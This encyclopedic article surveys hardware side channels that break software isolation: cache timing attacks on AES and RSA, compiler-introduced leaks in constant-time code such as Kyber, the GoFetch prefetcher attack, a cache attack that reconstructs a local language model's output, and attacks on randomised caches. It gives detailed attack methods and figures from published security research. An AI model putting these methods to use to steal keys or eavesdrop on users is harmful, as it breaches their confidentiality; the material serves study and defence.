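# Side channels and hardware faults that break software isolation

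## What isolation promises and what the hardware does underneath

Software isolation is the practice of running several programs on one computer so that none can read or alter another's data without permission. Phones, laptops and cloud servers all depend on it. It should stop a game from learning the password typed into a banking app, and stop two companies that rent space on the same server from seeing each other's files. Operating systems enforce isolation by restricting which instructions a program may run and which memory it may access. These rules leave out the physical behaviour of a real processor, which takes time, draws power and stores bits as small electrical charges. Since the 1970s, people have found ways to reach protected data through these physical effects.

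### Processes, kernels and virtual machines

A process is a running program. According to the xv6 Guide's *Process overview*, a textbook chapter about a small teaching operating system, the process abstraction gives each program the illusion of having its own private machine, with its own processor and memory. According to MIT lecture notes from 2026, this illusion depends on two hardware features. The first is a pair of processor modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, which blocks certain privileged instructions, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in supervisor mode, which allows them. The second is virtual memory, which translates every address a program uses into a location in physical memory through a page table that only the kernel can change. Another program's private memory is not in that table, so the process has no address for reaching it.

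Virtual machines repeat the arrangement one level up. Each virtual machine emulates a whole computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines side by side, maintains a further set of page tables that maps each guest's apparent physical memory to the computer's real memory. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) calls virtual machines the foundational block of today's clouds, because they let a provider divide one large server among customers who have no reason to trust each other.

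### Architecture and microarchitecture

Page tables and privilege modes belong to the processor's architecture, the behaviour that its manual specifies for software. Arm's introductory guide *Learn the architecture* (2025) compares an architecture to a contract between hardware and software. The microarchitecture is how a particular processor fulfils that contract, including its caches, its predictors and the number of cycles each instruction takes. Arm's Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A72 implement the same architecture and run the same software unmodified, but their microarchitectures differ greatly. The A53 executes instructions in program order in an eight-stage pipeline, while the A72 reorders them and has a pipeline of fifteen or more stages.

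The contract between hardware and software does not specify how long anything takes. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*, trace this back to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, the industry has defined correct hardware by its functional behaviour, independent of timing. This let engineers make each generation faster without breaking old programs, and most of the speed came from having the processor keep information about its recent work. But that information makes one program run faster or slower depending on what another program did before it. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) conclude in *No Security Without Time Protection* that a manufacturer can truthfully claim that its chip works as specified, while an operating system that relies on the specification still cannot stop the chip from leaking information.

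### Timing a single read

The cache is the clearest case. Main memory is slow, so processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories close to the core. A read that finds its data there is a hit, and one that must go to main memory is a miss. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, report that a hit in the innermost cache takes roughly 0.3 nanoseconds, while a read from main memory takes 50 to 150 nanoseconds.

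A cache stores data in fixed-size blocks called lines, and each block of memory can go only into one small group of lines, called its set. If a line holds B bytes and the cache has S sets of W lines each, the cache holds B × S × W bytes, and the block containing address a belongs in set ⌊a/B⌋ mod S. The innermost data cache of the Athlon 64, a processor that Tromer and colleagues attacked, had 64-byte lines, 512 sets and two lines per set, for a total of 64 kilobytes. Any three blocks that belong in the same set of that cache compete for two places, even if they come from different programs. Page tables prevent one process from reading another's cached data, but they don't hide which sets the other process has been using.

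To tell a cache hit from a miss, a program reads the processor's cycle counter, reads the memory address, reads the counter again and subtracts. In 2014 Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, made 100,000 such measurements of each kind on an Intel desktop processor. Virtually every read from the innermost cache took 44 cycles, including measurement overhead. More than 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took fewer than 200. With a cut-off at 120 cycles, the test almost never misclassifies a read on a quiet machine. The timings vary between processors, so an attacker has to calibrate the cut-off for each one.

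Flush+Reload applies this test to memory that attacker and victim share, such as the single copy of a common code library that an operating system keeps for all programs. The attacker flushes one line of the library out of the cache, waits, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means that someone else, presumably the victim, used the line in the meantime. The method can detect the use of a single cache line, but according to TU Graz (2025) teaching slides, it requires shared memory and the flush instruction, which is unavailable to JavaScript in a web page, for example.

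Prime+Probe, which dates from 2005, needs neither shared memory nor a flush instruction. The attacker fills the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means the victim has pushed out the attacker's lines and must have used that cache set. This is less precise than identifying the individual line. Tromer and colleagues point out that adding random delays to the victim's work does not help, because the attacker times only its own reads.

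Both measurements show the attacker which cache lines or sets the victim touched, but none of the victim's data. This is harmful when a secret determined which ones were touched. Fast software versions of AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, at the time looked up precomputed tables, and the position of each of the first lookups was a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key. An attacker who knows the message and sees which line a lookup touched can therefore narrow down the key byte. A 64-byte line holds sixteen table entries, so sixteen candidates remain for each key byte, and lookups in the cipher's next round narrow those to one. Tromer and colleagues recovered the complete key of an encrypted Linux disk from 800 writes to a file, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. Yarom and Falkner attacked RSA, a public-key cipher, in the encryption program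 GnuPG, which did an extra multiplication for every 1 in the private key and skipped it for every 0. By watching the lines that held the code, they recovered on average 96.7% of the key's bits from one signature, with the spy and the victim in separate virtual machines.

Both demonstrations had favourable conditions. The disk experiment used a simpler encryption mode than the recommended one, and the attacker knew where the tables lay in memory. The GnuPG machines were otherwise idle. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, a review of 83 papers on such attacks, warn that laboratory results are not comparable to results from a busy cloud server, and that a new processor generation can stop a published attack from working. The experiments prove that the leak exists and can reveal a whole key, but it is harder to say how often an attacker could use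 it in the field.

### Side channels, covert channels and fault attacks

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its duration or power use, that reveals a secret. Caches are only one source. Hill and colleagues recall a 1970s attack on TENEX, an early operating system that compared a submitted password with the stored one letter by letter and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place the guess across the boundary between two pages of memory, observe whether the comparison reached the second page, and so confirm the password one letter at a time. An eight-letter password from an alphabet of 26 would then take at most 208 guesses, instead of about 209 billion.

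A covert channel uses the same kind of by-product on purpose. Two parties forbidden to communicate agree on a code. For example, one fills the cache to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0, and the other times its accesses to the cache. Security engineers long considered covert channels less of a threat than side channels because they require an accomplice on the inside. Ge and colleagues disagree, partly because Spectre, a family of attacks on branch prediction, makes the victim's own code send the data in place of an accomplice, and partly because a clever attacker may turn any covert channel into a side channel.

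In a fault attack, the hardware computes or stores a wrong value. An attacker can cause this by disturbing the chip's voltage or, as in Rowhammer, by using ordinary memory accesses to flip bits in memory. A flipped bit breaks the architecture's guarantees, whereas a processor that leaks data through its cache still follows its architecture. The seL4 kernel has a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions for this proof, including that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with and stays within its operating conditions. A fault attack violates these assumptions, but a timing leak can occur even when they hold, because the model does not cover fine-grained timing.

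What an attacker can observe or disturb depends on the attacker's position, that is, on what the attacker can already do:

- Send requests. A client on the network submits messages to a server and times the replies.
- Run code on the same machine. Yarom and Falkner's spy, in a virtual machine next to the victim's, is one example, and a cloud customer can rent such a place.
- Control the host system. Some processors offer protected regions of memory that are meant to be closed even to the operating system. MITRE's *CWE-1421*, an entry in a public catalogue of weaknesses, records a flaw that let code outside such a region, an Intel SGX enclave, get at data from inside it.
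- Hold the device. The owner or thief of a payment card can attach instruments to the chip and record its power use.

A defence that works against one position may be worthless against another. Separating customers' memory does nothing about an attacker who runs the hypervisor.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Before any of these attacks, Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked how a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data can be sure that the program does not pass the data to its owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that forbidding the program to write files or send messages is not enough. The program could also encode data in the bill for its services. It could open and close a file that the owner's program keeps trying to open, so that each success or failure conveys one bit. It could also vary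 how heavily it loads the system, and the owner could read the data from how much everything else slows down. Lampson noted that this last channel is noisy, but that a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

Lampson called channels not intended for communication "covert", and he thought a trustworthy system could deal with them. Its designer would have to list every channel and block each one, if necessary by slowing a program down or generating meaningless disk traffic. He described the number of channels as "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He conceded, however, that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

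In 1975, Steven Lipner described a tradeoff between leakage and speed that has been part of the subject ever since. He argued that closing timing channels would require each program to see a clock that depends only on its own activity, and that it was unclear whether this was possible, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. According to Purdue University course slides, he concluded that leaks through files and bills can be dealt with with little overhead, but that closing the covert channel seems to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

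### What it means to close a gap

When people say a gap is closed, they can mean three different things, and mixing these up causes much confusion.

In the strictest sense, closing the gap between what isolation promises and what the hardware does means that the hardware no longer leaks or faults. MITRE gives this approach its highest effectiveness rating for transient execution, which is work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards. If designers build the processor so that this work can never use forbidden data, an attacker has nothing to observe. MITRE gives a much lower rating, "limited", to allowing the forbidden access but suppressing the traces it leaves in one channel, because a processor has many other channels.

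A system can also keep an attacker from observing a leak that remains in the hardware. Ge and colleagues give two ways to do this for any shared component: divide it between the parties, or reset it to a fixed state whenever the processor switches from one party to the other. They tested the reset on three Intel processors and one Arm processor, all from 2011 to 2015. One program touched a chosen number of cache sets or ran a chosen pattern of jumps, and after the switch a second program timed its own work. A channel existed if the second program's timings varied with what the first had done. Using every reset operation that the architectures provided closed the channel through the data cache on all four chips. A channel through the record of recent branches, which the processor uses to predict the next ones, remained on all four. New microcode, the low-level code that a vendor can update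 after sale, later closed the remaining channels on the two newer Intel chips. Closing them still required flushing the entire cache at each switch, which took up to 12 milliseconds on the oldest machine, far too slow for everyday use.

In the last sense, a channel is closed when its leak is too small to matter. For a customer who will tolerate some leakage, Lampson's fallback is to put an upper bound on the channel's capacity, the rate at which it can carry information reliably, and accept leakage up to that bound. Oleksenko and colleagues describe how vendors fix some leaks in hardware or firmware and others in the operating system or hypervisor, and leave others unpatched because the impact looks low and the cost of a fix high. Such an unpatched leak counts as closed only if someone has bounded what it reveals and to whom. Published measurements are a weak basis for that bound because,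 as Fayolle and colleagues found, papers define even the error rate of a channel in incompatible ways.

Protection against faults can likewise mean that a memory chip no longer flips bits, that the attacker has no way to disturb the victim's data, or that the remaining flips are too rare to be useful.

It is an open question whether defenders can find and close every gap in a processor's isolation before its successor arrives, or whether a sufficiently capable attacker, human or machine, would always find one more. Programs share a finite number of components in any given processor. Ge and colleagues want vendors to extend the contract between hardware and software to guarantee that the operating system can divide or reset every one of them. If that guarantee held, no timing channels between programs would remain. But vendors do not publish a full list of the components, and researchers searching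 without one keep finding new leaks. In 88 machine-days of automated tests on six Intel and AMD processors, Oleksenko and colleagues found four leaks that nobody had reported before, as well as all the known types that their setup could detect. Each new processor generation also brings undocumented changes, which may disable an old attack but may just as easily enable another.

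## Constant-time cryptographic code and what undermines it

Cryptographic libraries are a common target for side-channel attacks because a key is small and whoever obtains it can read everything it protects. Their main defence is constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. Such code may still take longer to process a longer message, but its running time must not depend on the key. The rules for writing it grew out of attacks published between 1996 and 2006. They stop those attacks if the compiler preserves them in the machine code and the processor does nothing with the data beyond what the program requests. Researchers have since found that both conditions fail in widely used products.

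### Kocher's timing attack

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, a method for two parties to agree on a shared key over an open line, both compute yˣ mod n, where x is the secret key and an eavesdropper can learn y and n. The simplest program goes through the bits of x, multiplying a running result by y if the bit is 1, skipping the multiplication if it is 0, and then squaring the result. In 1996 Kocher showed, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, that an attacker can recover x from the total time of each computation. Yarom and Falkner later exploited a similar skipped step in GnuPG by watching the cache.

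The total time is T = e + t₁ + … + t_w, where tᵢ is the time spent on bit i of a w-bit key x and e is the measurement error. Each tᵢ varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker who knows the first few bits of x can redo the victim's calculation up to that point for every recorded y, guess the next bit, and subtract the time the guessed step should have taken. A correct guess removes that step's variation, so the variance of the remaining times falls by Var(t). If the guess is wrong, the subtracted times are unrelated to the victim's computation, and the variance rises by about the same amount. The attacker keeps the guess that gives the smaller variance and continues to the next bit. The attacker soon notices a mistake, because no later guess reduces the variance, and can go back and correct it.

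Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium running the RSAREF cryptographic toolkit. One exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.235 milliseconds. With 250 timings, the right guess gave the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88%. The timings were accurate, and Kocher noted that large measurement errors would require more of them.

Adding random delays is a weak defence, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. Kocher estimated that an attack needing 1,000 timings when they vary by 10 milliseconds would need about ten million if the defender added delays varying by a second. Those delays would slow every operation by several seconds. Kocher preferred blinding, in which the program multiplies y by a secret random number before the exponentiation and removes its effect afterwards. The attacker then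 doesn't know which numbers the processor is working on and cannot predict any tᵢ. Kocher conceded that blinding does not provably prevent the attack. He thought the alternative, software that always takes the same time, was hard to write because compiler optimisations, cache hits and instruction timings can all bring variation back.

### How a table lookup gives away half a key byte

The cache attacks on AES exploit its first table lookups. Each lookup reads the entry at position p XOR k, where p is a message byte, k is a key byte, and XOR outputs a 1 wherever two bits differ. If p is 0011 1010 and k is 0101 0000, the program reads entry 0110 1010. With sixteen entries to a cache line, the first four bits, 0110, determine the line, and the last four determine the place within it. An attacker who sees that the program used line 0110 can XOR this with the first half of p, 0011, to get 0101,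 the first half of k. Repeating this for all sixteen key bytes reveals 64 of the key's 128 bits.

A real attacker sees the lines used during the whole encryption, which looks up each of the main tables 36 times. Tromer and colleagues calculate that if one lookup misses a given line, the other 35 also miss it with probability (1 − 16/256)³⁵, or about 10%. The attacker tests each candidate for half a key byte against many messages. The right candidate always points to a line that the program used, while a wrong one points to an unused line about one time in ten, so a few dozen relevant messages are enough to tell them apart. The attacker then finds the missing halves using second-round lookups that each depend on the missing halves of four key bytes, testing the 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations in the same way. Against a simple program that called the OpenSSL library, recovering the whole key took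 300 encryptions on an Athlon 64 and 16,000 on a Pentium 4E, whose timings were less stable.

Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2006) published the first version of this work in *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures*. Bernstein (2005) had independently announced extracting a complete AES key from a network server on another computer, also running OpenSSL. He explained in *AES cache timing attack*, a June 2005 mailing-list message, that the timings gave 105 bits of the key and that searching the remaining 2²³ possibilities found the rest. His method used no model of the cache and looked only for statistical patterns in encryption times. This made it simple and portable, but it needed reference measurements from an identical machine with a known key. When Tromer and colleagues ran it against the encrypted Linux disk that their own method had broken, it found no signal in ten hours.

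### The rules, and a choice without a branch

Constant-time code must not branch on a secret, use one to compute a memory address, or pass one to an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs, such as division on many processors.

Programmers often have to replace a choice between two values. The natural way to write it breaks the rule on branches:

```
if (bit) r = x; else r = y;
```

The constant-time version computes both possibilities and uses a mask to keep one of them:

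```
mask = 0 - bit;                  // all ones if bit is 1, all zeros if bit is 0
r = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

Suppose x is 1100 and y is 1010. If the secret bit is 1, the mask is 1111, so the first half of the expression gives 1100, the second gives 0000, and r is 1100. If the bit is 0, the mask is 0000 and r is 1010. The processor runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses in both cases.

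Constant-time code can be much slower. Tromer and colleagues point out that AES can be implemented without tables, using only logical and arithmetic operations, and would then be immune to their attack but slow. The speed of the table version was a major reason AES won the competition to become the standard.

Constant-time rules cover only the work that a program specifies. Code that follows them can still leak secrets through changes in the processor's clock speed, as in the Hertzbleed attack, or through instructions that the processor runs after a wrong prediction, as in Spectre.

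### Compilers that put the branch back

Most cryptographic code is written in C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The compiler must preserve the program's result but not its timing, so it can replace a mask with a branch that gives the same result.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries that aim to resist side channels, targeting six kinds of processor and using more than twenty versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM at several optimisation levels. They then ran each program in an emulator, changing only the secret key between runs, and recorded every jump and memory address, so any difference between the recordings had to come from the key.

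Of the 5,716 binaries they built, 7.5% contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% contained at least one memory access that did. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of these leaks. HACL* chose between two values with a mask like the one above, but several versions of LLVM replaced the mask with a branch on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors. On some older Arm and MIPS processors, LLVM instead computed the address of the chosen value, which breaks the rule against secret-dependent addresses. The verification covered the source code, not the changes the compiler made afterwards.

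Switching off optimisation does not solve the problem. Even at its lowest optimisation setting, GCC added a secret-dependent branch to the 128-bit addition in Botan, another library. There is also no safe way of writing a mask. One widely copied routine stayed constant-time under every compiler in the study, but secret-dependent operations appeared when the researchers moved its mask into a separate function.

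These percentages are a poor estimate of how many systems an attacker could break. Schneider and colleagues did not try to recover keys, and they note that some of the leaks may be useless. Leaks were also more common on RISC-V, MIPS and 32-bit x86 than on the processors in most of today's computers. But the researchers compared only eight recordings per test and ignored instructions with variable timing, so they must have missed some leaks.

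### Two leaks in a post-quantum standard

Two leaks in Kyber show the harm such changes can do. Kyber is a key-agreement method meant to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST has standardised it as ML-KEM. Its designers published reference code whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets, and many libraries adopted that code.

The Kyber reference implementation has a routine that uses masks to turn each bit of a secret message into one of two numbers. Purnal reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, replaced the masks with a branch in versions 15 to 18 under several common settings. PQShield, where Purnal works, points out that the routine looks correct in the source. Both sides of a key agreement run it. According to *CVE-2024-36405* (2024), the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability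 database (NVD), a program on the same machine could recover an entire ML-KEM-512 key in about ten minutes by timing complete decapsulations, the step that uses the receiver's private key. The liboqs library fixed the problem in version 0.10.1. Some compiler settings avoid the branch, but NVD cautions against relying on them.

The other leak came from Kyber's reference code dividing secret values by 3329, the modulus Kyber uses for its arithmetic. Compilers usually turn division by a fixed number into a multiplication, which is faster and, on most processors, takes the same time whatever the values. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, found that GCC keeps the slow division when a programmer asks for small code, a common choice for embedded devices. On one type of processor it did so even when optimising for speed. A programmer who compiled the code once and inspected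 the result could easily have missed the leak.

On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division took 20 cycles longer once the dividend reached 3329. The attacker can send ciphertexts for the victim to decrypt, and can choose them so that a particular dividend reaches 3329 only if one number in the secret key has a certain value. For one such ciphertext, the dividend was computed from 208 − 72s, where s is a secret number between −3 and 3. If s is 3, the result is negative and wraps round to 3321, which makes the division slow, while every other value of s makes it fast. Repeating this with other ciphertexts and averaging out the noise recovered the full key in all ten attempts, which took two to four hours each.

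A similar division in another part of the code was easier to exploit. On a Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, Bernstein and colleagues recovered a Kyber768 key within four minutes in all ten attempts. The chip counted its own cycles exactly, but the attack also worked when a separate connected device did the timing. On the larger Cortex-A55, they needed almost 37 million decapsulations and reported a single successful test.

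### Checking the machine code, or proving the compiler

Since the leak arises during compilation, the natural response is to check the compiled code. Bernstein and colleagues modified Valgrind, a tool that runs a program and tracks its use of memory, to flag variable-time instructions that operate on data marked as secret. The modified tool detected the Kyber divisions and, when run on more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic algorithms, flagged other potential leaks. Schneider and colleagues argue that libraries should run such checks on every release, for every processor and compiler they support. Libsodium, whose developers test it on more than 20 platforms, had only two flagged issues in their study, though it is the smallest of the eight libraries studied and offers fewer algorithms.

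Tools that test a running program can find leaks but cannot prove their absence, because they check only the paths the program takes during a test. Mathematical analysis of the compiled binary can prove that it has none, but the proof covers only that binary. A library would therefore have to distribute verified binaries for each type of processor, and users who compiled the source themselves would lose the guarantee. Some developers instead write critical routines in assembly language, which compilers don't rewrite, and verify those. They have to repeat the work for each type of processor, so less popular processors tend not to get verified routines.

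Another approach is to prove that the compiler keeps constant-time code constant-time. Researchers have done this for a version of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Schneider and colleagues found that such compilers are rarely used because they support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM. This work is most advanced for ML-KEM. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) is about preserving the scheme's formal security, meaning its resistance to an attacker who may submit ciphertexts of their choice, through compilation. The implementation is written in Jasmin, a language designed for fast cryptographic code with a verified compiler. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that formally verified code for ML-KEM was available in several software ecosystems by November 2026.

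### Prefetchers that treat data as addresses

A proof about machine code still depends on the assumption that the processor reads only the addresses the program gives it, which is false on Apple's M-series chips.

A processor's prefetcher loads data into the cache before a program requests it. Ordinary prefetchers predict the next address from the addresses the program has used so far, and in constant-time code these don't depend on secrets. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the contents of memory. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored there. This helps programs that follow chains of addresses through memory, but the prefetcher can use a secret value as an address even if the program never does.

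In 2022, the Augury research project showed that Apple's M-series chips contain such a prefetcher. It seemed to be active only when a program stepped through a list of addresses and followed each one, which cryptographic code does not normally do. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) repeated the experiments on an M1, removing these conditions one at a time, and found that a single read was enough to activate the prefetcher. When the read brought a cache line into the innermost cache, the prefetcher followed every value in that line that looked like an address, whatever program the line belonged to.

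Values in a cryptographic program rarely look like addresses by chance, so the attacker sends the victim an input that, once mixed with the key, produces something resembling an address only if a guess about the key is right. The attacker then uses Prime+Probe to check whether the prefetcher loaded anything. In RSA, the private key contains a large prime number p, and decryption begins by taking the remainder of the ciphertext c modulo p. If c is smaller than p, the remainder is c itself, so an address hidden in c stays intact. If c is larger, the remainder is a different number and the address is lost. Each test therefore shows whether c is above or below p, and repeated tests reveal p one bit at a time. Once the attacker has 560 of its 1,024 bits, a known mathematical method supplies the rest. Kocher described a similar comparison in 1996 using timing, since the remainder took an average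 of 42 microseconds to compute if the input was below p and 74 if it was above.

Chen and colleagues recovered complete keys from four implementations that their developers had written to be constant-time. The times are averages over three runs on an M1:

| Scheme | Software | Time on the victim's machine | Computation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Go's standard library | 49 minutes | almost none |
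| Diffie-Hellman, 2048-bit | OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | almost none |
| Kyber-512 | reference code | 59 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Dilithium-2 (digital signatures) | Cloudflare's CIRCL | 10 hours | about 5 hours |

The Dilithium figure does not include collecting four billion signatures beforehand. In every case the attacker had to run an ordinary program on the victim's computer and get the victim to use its key repeatedly on inputs the attacker chose. These conditions are hard to meet on a personal laptop. OpenSSL's developers replied that they do not try to prevent attacks from the same machine, and Go's developers rated the problem as low severity. Kyber and Dilithium's designers agreed that the lasting fix has to come from the hardware.

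### Timing modes on Arm and Intel

Recent processors let software request that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle. Arm calls this data-independent timing (DIT), and Intel calls its version data operand independent timing (DOIT). Neither mode makes secret-dependent branches or addresses safe, but each can help against leaks through prefetchers. Chen and colleagues found that setting Arm's DIT bit switches off the prefetcher on Apple's M3. The bit does not do this on the M1 or M2. According to the *GoFetch* project page, the developer Hector Martin found another setting in April 2024 that disables the prefetcher on those two chips, but only the operating system's kernel can change it, and macOS did not then offer a way to do so.

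This left programmers with partial remedies on M1 and M2 machines. A library can run its cryptography on the chip's slower efficiency cores, where the prefetcher is inactive, but Apple could enable it there in a later chip without telling anyone. Blinding works for some algorithms because it keeps the attacker from controlling intermediate values, but each implementation needs its own changes, which make some schemes slow.

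Intel's 13th-generation Raptor Lake processors also have a data-dependent prefetcher. Chen and colleagues judged it safe from their attack because it activates under narrower conditions. Software can also disable it through DOIT. In December 2024, they announced follow-up work in which Intel's prefetcher leaked information even when the value it followed was not a valid address. The narrower conditions therefore may not protect a library that does not request DOIT.

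## Caches redesigned to stop leaking: randomisation and partitioning

Constant-time coding protects only programs written this way, and few outside cryptography are. Ordinary software routinely reads memory at addresses that depend on private data. Computer designers have therefore tried to protect all programs by changing the cache itself. Randomised caches scramble where each piece of memory is stored, so an attacker does not know which cache locations to watch. Partitioned caches give different programs separate parts of the cache.

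### Eviction sets

Prime+Probe requires the attacker to fill a cache set with its own data. A set typically has 8 to 32 places, called ways. To fill a set with 16 ways, the attacker needs at least 16 addresses that belong in the same set as the victim's data. Such a group is called an eviction set because reading all of it pushes the victim's line out of the cache.

Eviction sets are easy to build for the innermost cache, which typically has 64 sets of 64-byte lines. Each way therefore holds 4,096 bytes, the size of a memory page. Address translation preserves an address's offset within its page, so a program can tell from that offset which set the address belongs in.

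The last-level cache, which all of a processor's cores share, is much larger. An address's set there depends on its location in physical memory, which page tables hide from programs, and on a mapping that manufacturers usually don't document, so the attacker has to find eviction sets by trial. The early method starts with a pool of random addresses big enough to evict the target, then removes them one at a time, testing whether the rest still evict it. In a cache with 1,024 sets of 16 ways, the pool holds about 16,384 addresses and each test reads most of them, so the search takes on the order of 16,384², or about 270 million, reads.

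### Reading a language model's output

In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used cache observations to reconstruct text written by a language model running on the user's own computer. The model produces words or fragments of words, called tokens, each represented by a number. To display a token, the software looks up its number in a table of character strings. This lookup leaves a trace in the cache that depends on the token.

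If the table starts at a page boundary and each entry takes E bytes, the entry for token r maps to set ⌊(rE mod 4096)/64⌋ of the innermost cache. With 32-byte entries, token 1,000 starts 32,000 bytes into the table, which is 3,328 bytes into a page, so it maps to set 52. About 500 tokens share each set in Phi-3-mini, one of the models attacked, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. In Llama-3, about 2,000 tokens share each set.

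The attacker's program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same physical core as the victim. Many processors allow this by running two threads on each core at once. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker sends its own prompts to the model and records the cache activity for each token of the replies.
2. When someone else uses the model, the attacker applies Flush+Reload to the shared library code that performs the lookup, to learn when a token is about to appear. This caught 97.66% of 1.2 million calls with no false alarms.
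3. The attacker immediately runs Prime+Probe on all 64 sets. On the desktop test machine, the measurement began 8 microseconds after the trigger and lasted 15.
4. Software sorts each measurement into one of 64 groups, and a second language model translates the sequence of groups into text.

The translation step is essential because a classifier that tried to identify tokens from single measurements was right less than 1% of the time. Translation helps, since only a few sequences of words make sense together. For the first step, 250 prompts over about six minutes gave nearly the same accuracy as an unlimited number.

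Weiss and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. For the first 32 tokens of general conversation on the desktop machine, it accepted 62% of reconstructions from Phi-3-mini and 45% from Llama-3. On a newer Intel processor, the figures fell to 38% and 32%. These tests matched separately recorded cache traces to existing texts. When they recorded a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, the success rate was 30%. GPT-4.1-mini was also a lenient judge, accepting a sentence in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi".

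An earlier attack, *I Know What You Said* (2025), recovered output text with an average letter-by-letter similarity of 94.8%. According to Weiss and colleagues, it works only if the attacker and the model share memory that holds the model's data, and if the main processor rather than the graphics chip performs the model's first lookup. Their own attack needs only shared program code, which operating systems provide by default.

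Weiss and colleagues also tried Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, but that cache was too large and slow to check during the brief lookup. The designs below randomise the last-level cache, so they would not stop this attack. Running only one thread per core would stop it, but can reduce performance by 25% to 35%.

### CEASER and ScatterCache

CEASER, which Moinuddin Qureshi of Georgia Tech proposed in 2018, encrypts each address with a secret key held in the hardware and uses the result to choose the cache set. Neighbouring lines end up in unrelated sets, and an attacker without the key cannot calculate which addresses share a set. The attacker can still search for such addresses, so CEASER periodically changes the key and gradually moves every line to its new set. Qureshi chose to change the key often enough to defeat the search that removes one address at a time.

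Qureshi (2019) then found a much faster search, whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the pool, not its square. The search removes addresses in groups. If 16 of the addresses in a pool are needed to evict the target and the attacker splits the pool into 17 groups, at least one group contains none of the 16, and the attacker can remove it. In the example above, this reduces the search from about 270 million reads to about 260,000. To defeat this search, CEASER would have to change its key after about three accesses per cache line, and each change discards some of the cache's contents.

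Two designs from 2019 give each address several possible sets. CEASER-S divides the ways into two halves with separate encryption, and the hardware picks a half at random each time it loads a line. Werner, Unterluggauer and colleagues (2019) introduced ScatterCache, which gives every way its own mapping, so an address in a 16-way cache has 16 possible places in unrelated sets. The mapping also depends on who is using the memory, so two programs that read the same library can have separate copies in the cache.

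If a cache has S sets and K separate mappings, the probability that a random address shares a set with the victim's address in every mapping is 1/S^K. With 1,024 sets, that is about one in a million for two mappings and one in 10⁴⁸ for sixteen. The CEASER-S paper concluded that its cache could wait for 100 accesses per line before changing its key, and the ScatterCache paper suggested that ScatterCache might never need to change its key.

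### Eviction sets that work some of the time

Both conclusions wrongly assumed that attackers need eviction sets that work nearly every time. An address that matches the victim's in only one mapping can evict the victim's data whenever the hardware happens to put both in the part of the cache that uses that mapping. With two mappings and 1,024 sets, about one random address in 512 matches in this way, and a large enough collection of them evicts the victim's data with a useful probability.

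In *Systematic Analysis of Randomization-based Protected Cache Architectures* (2021), Purnal, Giner and colleagues described Prime+Prune+Probe, an efficient way to find addresses likely to evict a victim's cache line. The attacker loads many random addresses and discards those that push each other out, until all the remaining ones are in the cache together. The attacker then triggers the victim's access and reads the remaining addresses again. If one is no longer cached, the victim's line probably took its place, so the attacker keeps that address. This cut the number of memory accesses needed for some attacks from more than 10³⁰ to fewer than 10⁷. Purnal and colleagues also found a weakness in CEASER-S's encryption that lets an attacker bypass the randomisation entirely, however often the key changes.

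Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks!*, analysed how effective such partial eviction sets are. In CEASER-S with two mappings, 25 addresses evicted the target 30% of the time, and the attacker could find them in as few as 350,000 accesses, before the key changed at 1.6 million. For ScatterCache with eight mappings, Song and colleagues cite the designers' estimate that an eviction rate of 99% requires about 275 addresses, which take 33.5 million evictions to find. A set of 68 addresses with a 30% rate takes only 1.1 million. If the attacker uses this smaller set 20 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The attacker must flush its own addresses between attempts so that the hardware assigns them new random places.

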